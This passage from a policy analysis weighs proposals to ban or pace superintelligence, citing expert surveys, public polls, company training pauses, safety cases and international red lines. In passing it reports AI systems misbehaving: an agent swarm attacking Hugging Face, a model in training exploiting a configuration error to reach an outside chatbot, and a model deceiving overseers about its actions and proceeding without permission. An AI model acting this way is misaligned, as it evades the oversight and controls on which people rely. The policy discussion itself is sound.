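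In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti rejects pacing development, the alternative that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI favored in September 2026. He writes that moving more slowly toward superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. That would be true if developers wasted the extra time, but supporters of pacing intend to use it to work on safeguards. Miotti would keep other AI legal and considers it vital for defense, science and economic competitiveness. FLI likewise wants controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. Both assume that regulators can separate such tools from work that leads to superintelligence. It is not obvious that they can, because a single general-purpose model can write software, help with biology and assist in designing its successor.

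Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former health minister, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the race between companies. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he observes that each company speeds up because its competitors do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt sees no sign that companies can or will arrange a pause themselves, so he thinks governments must.

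His precedents are the nuclear arms treaty of the 1980s, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified, and Britain's rules for in vitro fertilization. The treaties show that rivals can agree, but they concerned weapons whose effects everyone had seen. Britain's IVF law dates from 1990, twelve years after British doctors delivered the first IVF baby. A better example is that law's ban on keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, which was passed when nobody knew how to keep one alive that long. Scientists came close to the limit only in 2016. So a legislature can ban something that is not yet possible and have researchers respect the ban, at least where few of them stand to make a fortune by breaking it.

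### Until when?

The signatories do not all want the same thing. Bengio speaks of what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he at least allows that it may go ahead one day. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would by definition be a power we could neither understand nor control. If that were true, no discovery could satisfy the first condition, and Fry's conditional ban would be permanent in practice. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating such machines immoral as well as dangerous, and evidence of safety would not answer his moral objection. The wording is broad enough for all of them to sign, which is useful for a campaign, but the coalition would probably split if someone produced serious evidence that superintelligence could be safe.

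Miotti states no condition for lifting the ban in either essay, while Hunt wants a prohibition "for the foreseeable future". According to Common Dreams, the American bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligence completely.

A conditional ban makes sense only if somebody is working to meet the condition, so a government that adopts one must decide which research stays legal, who pays for it and who judges the results. A permanent ban is simpler to run, but it would give up the benefits of superintelligence forever, whatever scientists later learned, which even Bostrom thought would be a tragedy.

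### What would count as scientific consensus

FLI did not say who would judge whether its conditions had been met. A body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists assess published research and governments approve the summary, could do it. A national regulator could decide instead, or someone could survey researchers. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll Bryson Gillette conducted for FLI, found that Americans most often chose international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. AI companies came fourth, behind national regulators and independent scientific organizations.

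The judge would also need a threshold for acceptable risk. Two scientists may agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% but disagree about whether that is safe. How much risk to accept is not a scientific question, so even if scientists agreed on all the facts, that would not settle whether the first condition had been met.

Experts are nowhere near agreement about the facts. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. One of its questions is how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered this version of the question, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

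AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The organizers wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. They analyzed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

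The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double the median. The low response rate is another reason for caution, because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer, or less likely if they are too busy. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

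These figures are also hard to use in judging a ban because the question concerns future AI in general and doesn't specify what governments will do about it. A researcher who expects progress to stall, or strict laws to arrive in time, could answer 1% and still think that building superintelligence tomorrow would be madness. Wording strongly affects experts' answers too. In the same survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 56-year gap probably comes from how people react to the two descriptions.

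Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the middle half of the answers on extinction runs from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Smaller surveys show similar disagreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of such a catastrophe before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, others thought the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

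Surveys on other questions often get mixed up with these. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a study in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The study defined such harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier development, but they could support this policy for many reasons besides extinction.

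In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38%. To find out why informed people remain so far apart, the Institute then organized an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people from opposing sides worked together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

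The participants read and discussed one another's arguments, then looked for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds. Neither group changed its views much. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups differed less about the next few years of AI than about how the world works, including how quickly it changes and how much evidence a prediction of unprecedented disaster requires. They were much closer on the next thousand years, over which the skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the concerned group gave 40%.

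In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later work by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how forecasters used this event to support opposite views. Those who expected early government restrictions took it as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected late restrictions argued that such voluntary restraint takes the place of government action.

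All this makes the first condition very demanding. Scientists do not broadly agree today that superintelligence will be safe, so a ban on the Statement's terms would apply. But people have studied each other's arguments at length and still disagree widely, so a few more years of experience with AI may not bring them together, even if those years go well. A ban that waits for consensus could easily last decades. Some signatories would not see that as a drawback, but anyone who hopes to see superintelligence built safely should want a more precise test than consensus.

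### What the public has said

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its poll along with the Statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and gave them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. In the poll, 64% said developers should either prove superhuman AI safe and controllable before building it or never build it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides this group into 34% who would wait for safety and 30% who would never allow it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, which FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) treats as support for the status quo.

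Max Tegmark, FLI's president, concluded in the announcement that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which overstates the poll's result. Bryson Gillette counted 16% as "bought in" to superhuman AI, including people content to leave it to normal business processes, and another 16% as ambiguous. Some people in these two groups might object to a race, but the poll does not show that they all do.

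Since then, several pollsters have asked Americans about related subjects. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which most questions offered a choice between two policies. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill in September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults from the same month. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC.

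| Where the result appears | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Superhuman AI only once proven safe, or never | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
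| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Common Dreams | A temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| The Straits Times | Slowing AI development | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Los Angeles Times | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for the temporary ban falls from 63% to 21% when the alternative is mandatory standards rather than no regulation. Most of its supporters evidently wanted some protection and chose the ban when nothing milder was available. Support for the Statement could still be higher than 21%, because the ban in that survey covered every system more powerful than today's, which is much broader than a ban on superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute did not offer voters a choice between standards and the narrower ban.

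The 82% figure is closest to the Statement's first condition, but it probably overstates support because the question asked people whether they agreed with a reasonable-sounding sentence, and some people agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. Bryson Gillette's results show signs of this. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development had more support than any other approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. The Data for Progress question combined a pause with a permanent ban, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 68% wanted only one of them.

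Despite these differences, the polls give a fairly consistent picture of American opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* reported in May 2023 that most Americans already thought AI could threaten civilization. None of the polls comes close to showing strong public support for building superintelligence now, so the second condition is unmet, at least in the United States. But they don't show that most Americans would choose a prohibition over strict rules.

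### Whose consent, and why it should matter

The moral case for requiring public consent is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complains in the announcement that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether this is acceptable. Developers of superintelligence would in effect enroll everyone in a dangerous trial, and doctors may not do that to patients without their consent, even if the drug would probably help them.

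In medicine, however, each patient can refuse. If everyone on Earth had that right, one person could block superintelligence forever, so a majority has to decide for everyone. FLI does not specify which majority. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and people in other countries would die in the same catastrophe. Elected governments could decide for their citizens, but they may not follow the polls or even their own legislators. When more than 70 British lawmakers asked their government to back a ban in September 2026, it replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

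Critics reply that majorities judge technical risks badly. A famous example comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), in which two groups of laypeople ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic did not attribute the difference simply to public ignorance. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths in a typical year, while laypeople also cared whether a danger was unfamiliar, whether people had chosen it, and whether it could kill a great many at once. Superintelligence has no annual deaths to count, so discussion of its risk is mostly about these other concerns.

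Bryson Gillette's poll offers some support for trusting the public. Respondents answered 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among those who did best, 72% would forbid superhuman AI or make it wait for proof of safety, compared with 49% of those who did worst. Learning more about AI might therefore increase support for a ban. But the questions covered whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown, so a high score partly reflects having heard alarming news about AI. Self-rated knowledge also showed a different pattern. Among people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, a larger share than among the adults who scored lowest.

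The better answer to the critics is that the public can consent without estimating the risk itself. Scientists can estimate it, as far as anyone can, and the public can then decide whether the benefits justify it. This division of labor is sensible, but it makes public consent depend on expert agreement, because people cannot give informed consent to a danger that one expert puts at a fraction of one percent and another at 80%.

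The public might also withhold consent after scientists had agreed that superintelligence was safe. Leading scientific academies have concluded that the genetically modified crops on sale are as safe to eat as conventional ones, yet many Europeans still reject them and most European countries grow none. Under the Statement, the public could similarly keep superintelligence banned, even if the scientists were right and people were dying of diseases it would have cured.

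## The case for continuing at a controlled pace with safeguards in place first

Supporters of pacing would let AI development continue as long as the safeguards needed for each step are in place before it begins. A developer would only have to show that the next training run or model is safe, not that superintelligence in general will be. That is a smaller question, and researchers can study it on existing systems.

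### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026, asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. All the signatories worked for companies that build frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on the first day, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324, which includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever.

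The think tank IFP finds three claims in the open letter from frontier lab employees: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to control its pace is a good way to deal with those risks. The signatories admit that nobody can easily predict how much automation would speed things up. They also say, in the text reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together.

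Supporting the option to slow down later is easier than supporting a slowdown now, which probably helps explain why fierce competitors could sign the same letter. OpenAI endorsed the letter while saying that pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". But the option is of little use unless somebody prepares it early. thezvi argues that governments and companies that don't prepare will later be unable to coordinate, or will have to do so by much worse means.

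### Amodei's three steps

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the slowdown to begin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no worse aligned than that one, could take over the entire internet.

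Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have much the same access as employees and could come from, for example, the testing organization METR. They would check that a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, Amodei would keep advanced chips away from China to stop it from using the slowdown to overtake the United States, according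 to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

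This is a good answer to the objection that a slowdown only postpones the danger. But if stronger models are better subjects for safety research, there will always be some reason to build one more before slowing down. Amodei needs a way to tell when the next model's risk to everyone else would outweigh what researchers could learn from it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

A precondition of this kind has four parts: a trigger (an event or measurement that makes the requirement apply), evidence of safety from the developer, an independent check of that evidence, and someone with the power to stop the work if the evidence falls short. American drug trials have all four. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it must send the Food and Drug Administration its results from laboratory and animal studies. The agency reviews them and can forbid the trial or halt it later. A missing part can make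 the others nearly useless. For example, if an evaluator finds a serious danger but no one has the power to stop the work, the developer can continue anyway.

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 show how many of these parts existed in practice. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments against attack and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones to gather more evidence of alignment, then restarted the large run on August 28.

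Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused the training run after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, which OpenAI had set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches this level, even one the company never plans to release. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

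In September, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a model in training exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that another AI model monitoring the training caught it. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after cutting the models off from the internet.

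| Part | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An attack, and signs that a model might reach a level set in advance | A breach of internet restrictions during training |
| Evidence | Attack tests, wider monitoring and smaller training runs | A specific repair: no internet access |
| Independent check | Internal advisers and a board committee only | The same |
| Power to stop | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI's leaders |

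The company was able and willing to stop, at some commercial cost. Its triggers for stopping were mostly accidents that had already happened. The evidence was real, but there was no published pass mark, so outsiders could not tell whether two weeks was too short or too long. METR investigated the July attack, but no independent body had to approve the restart.

In the same month, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not among the models whose training it had paused. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is closer to how a precondition should work, because the trigger was a routine event, the approaching release, and bad test results changed the decision before the public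 had the model.

### Safety cases before training

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* to make such checks routine for training as well. Structured safety documentation would be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, but doubts that it can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each new level of capability.

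The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behavior and how the company contains and monitors the model. In the process 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff fail to acknowledge a high-priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically. Discovering a new security hole that might invalidate the case also triggers a plan to pause the affected runs.

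The individual veto is the best feature of this design because one worried member can prevail over the majority. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and a scientist who uses it may delay a product that colleagues have spent months on. Outside auditors would have enough access to verify the argument but no veto. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also leave out the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since partly filled that gap. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and from there to release.

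Stopping a model has also become more practical. OpenAI now runs a central system called Control Room, and every research task needs its continuing permission to use a model. According to The Insider, it can halt a model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research stops until it is working again, so an attacker could not keep a model running by disabling the system.

### Giving the power to someone else

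In June, Amodei called for rules under which unsafe models could not remain on the market, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies, or testers they approve, would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Authorities could block training, internal use or release.

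The proposal therefore has all four parts, but it gives authorities two different grounds for stopping work. The first is that a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, which the authorities would have to show. The second is that a model has reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. The second ground puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell wants, but how well it would protect people depends on how demanding the standards are.

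The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. Suppose each model could design and train its successor in 30 days. Without a wait, there could be about 12 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to about four, and a 90-day wait to three. Even if the design work took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only six. The rule would matter little while each generation takes a year to build, but it would matter more as AI research speeds up. It would not limit how much more capable each generation could be, and one large jump might be enough to cause trouble.

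Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which would still allow about eight generations a year in the same example. Amodei has said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the delay, the company may use a new model for safety and security research once it has found the model safe for internal use. It has also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News adds that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready by then. Anthropic has specified which step must wait and what work must come first, but it alone will judge whether that work is good enough.

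*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) supports most of the principles but asks who would audit the risk assessments and who would decide whether they were good enough. It argues that a company could fairly easily satisfy the letter of such a law. It also says that evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. If this continues, it is a serious weakness, since Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to verify everything else.

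A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each threshold. Altman and Brockman favor basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could thus become much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. The proposal also leaves open how to enforce the limits.

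*Guardrails for Growth*, a November 2026 report by a House of Commons committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI and proposes a regulator with the power to halt training. Unlike an internal veto, this power would not depend on the developer's goodwill. But the regulator could halt only training within its jurisdiction, and most of the largest training runs take place in other countries.

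### Why companies find it hard to wait

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Under the revised policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for continuing is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. The careful company loses customers, researchers and influence over what others do, while the dangerous systems arrive at nearly the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. OpenAI promises to slow or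 stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but its framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

The argument is reasonable for any one company, but every company can make it. It also weakens the promise most when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. A developer that will pause only if it is well ahead bases its decision to stop on its rivals' progress rather than on the evidence of safety.

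Events later in the year showed that some delay is possible despite competition. OpenAI paused twice, and Anthropic postponed its training run, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. But these delays lasted weeks, while Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two. No company is likely to wait that long unless its rivals do too.

Agreements between companies could help, but so far they are voluntary. On September 29 Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. A company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can violate antitrust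 law, which is partly meant to stop companies from restricting supply together. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises AI companies on reducing that risk, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

A binding law would solve both problems, but Trump opposes such a law. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that after the November elections the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He expects more success with narrow measures that both parties already like, such as requiring companies to protect their models against theft before they train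 more powerful ones. That requirement would itself be a precondition for further development, and an inspector could check it more easily than a claim about alignment.

### Is slowing down enough, or even necessary?

Casar shares Miotti's objection that slowing down leaves the destination unchanged, and insists in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that the law must ban AI too powerful for people to control. Under a real precondition, however, a developer cannot reach that destination until it produces the required evidence. Unlike a conditional ban, this approach lets work continue up to the point where the evidence runs out, which teaches researchers more but brings them closer to the danger. Pacing is therefore safe only if they can recognize that point before they pass it.

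Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi asks how the company would find out in time, and whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but that reason would not apply if those states also stopped. His remaining reasons would be the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, which is the belief that supporters of a ban dispute most.

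Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has objected that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, pointing out that Meta delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can be cautious without a law, and a uniform slowdown would hold back developers whose safeguards are adequate. Requiring adequate safeguards first would delay only the developers that lack them. If companies already wait whenever they should, such a rule would add little beyond paperwork, but if some do not, Meta's caution will not protect everyone else from the consequences.

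Other critics distrust the people who propose pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when its head, Dario Amodei, suggested slowing down. A leader can benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But Amodei's proposed waiting period would burden the company with the best model most, which is some evidence against a purely selfish motive. He also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Legislators can adopt the parts they find convincing without trusting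 him, as long as they, not the companies, write the standards and choose the inspectors.

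## The case for shared principles and red lines

Laws and treaties on superintelligence face serious obstacles, including a likely presidential veto in the United States. Some people who want to guide its development therefore start with an easier step, asking scientists, companies and governments to agree publicly on principles for developing AI and a few red lines. They expect enforceable law to follow. A principle states an aim, such as keeping humans in control, while a red line forbids something outright. Neither has legal force until a government adopts it.

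A public agreement can still help, because each party learns from it what the others think. Suppose five companies would each rather not build AI that can copy itself, as long as the other four don't build it either. If each is unsure about the rest, all five may go ahead for fear of being left behind. When their heads all sign the same statement, each company learns that the others object too, and that the others know it objects. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and it can end a race that nobody wanted. Hassabis has said he would support a pause if everyone else joined, which suggests that the AI race is partly of this kind.

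If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge is not enough, and anyone who breaks the agreement would also have to lose more than they gain. A company that breaks a public promise may lose staff, customers or government contracts, but these losses could look small beside the profits from building superintelligence first.

Agreed wording can also become law. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no means of enforcing it, and diplomats turned much of it into two binding treaties in 1966. The research agenda *AI Red Lines* recommends that campaigners take a similar approach to AI by collecting the promises states have already made and showing diplomats that they can build on them.

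### From Asilomar to New Orleans

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought together more than 100 researchers and other experts at Asilomar, a conference center in California. The institute's *AI Principles* contains only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Under the last one, developers should build superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit humanity as a whole, not a single country or company. The 22nd requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly make them better or more numerous.

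Eventually 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others signed the principles, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. They did not agree to refrain from building superintelligence, nor did they agree on who decides which ideals count as widely shared and which measures count as strict. A company could therefore sincerely believe it was complying while doing almost anything. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 but did not make them binding.

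The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk on May 30, 2023. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested a single sentence because a longer letter would give people more to disagree with. Over 100 professors of AI signed, as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The organizers wanted to make it easier to speak openly about the most severe risks, and they succeeded, because researchers who worried about extinction could now see that many eminent colleagues did too. But the signatories did not commit to any specific action, and someone who considers preventing extinction a priority may still think the best way to do it is to build superintelligence before less careful people do.

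Red lines came next. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
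- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

The scientists wanted to require developers to show that their systems would not cross these lines. They presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

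The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and, according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, Anthropic's chief information security officer and a co-founder of OpenAI. The call does not specify any lines, but its website suggests some, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, forbidding AI to pass as human, and banning systems that people cannot immediately shut down. The organizers do not formally endorse any of these. They left out the word "extinction" because they thought it would put off most heads of state.

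Critics complained that most of the suggested red lines lack a clear threshold for when a system has crossed them, and that people may have signed with very different rules in mind. The organizers replied that the world should first agree to have red lines and then let a technical body define them, much as regulators set a maximum accident rate for nuclear plants. This order is sensible, but the agreement would not prohibit anything until the lines were defined. By the start of December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the organizers wanted.

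The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, which a coalition finalized in New Orleans in January 2026. It requires powerful systems to have an off-switch and prohibits designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It also includes a ban on developing superintelligence, similar to the one in the 2025 Statement, but its condition for lifting the ban is easier to meet because scientists would have to agree only that developers *can* build superintelligence safely, not that they *will*.

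Trade unions, evangelical leaders, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice all endorsed the Declaration, but they agreed only with its "spirit", so none of them is committed to any particular clause. Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that the organizers deliberately left out industry leaders such as Altman and Musk. This protected the text from companies that might have weakened it, but hardly anyone who signed could build the systems it forbids, so its effect depends on whether the signatories can persuade legislators. The scientists in Beijing, the organizers of the Global Call and the coalition in New Orleans all oppose self-copying and uncontrolled self-improvement in similar terms, which is some evidence that wording passes from one text to the next, as supporters of norms hope. None of these texts has legal force.

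### What governments agreed in 2026

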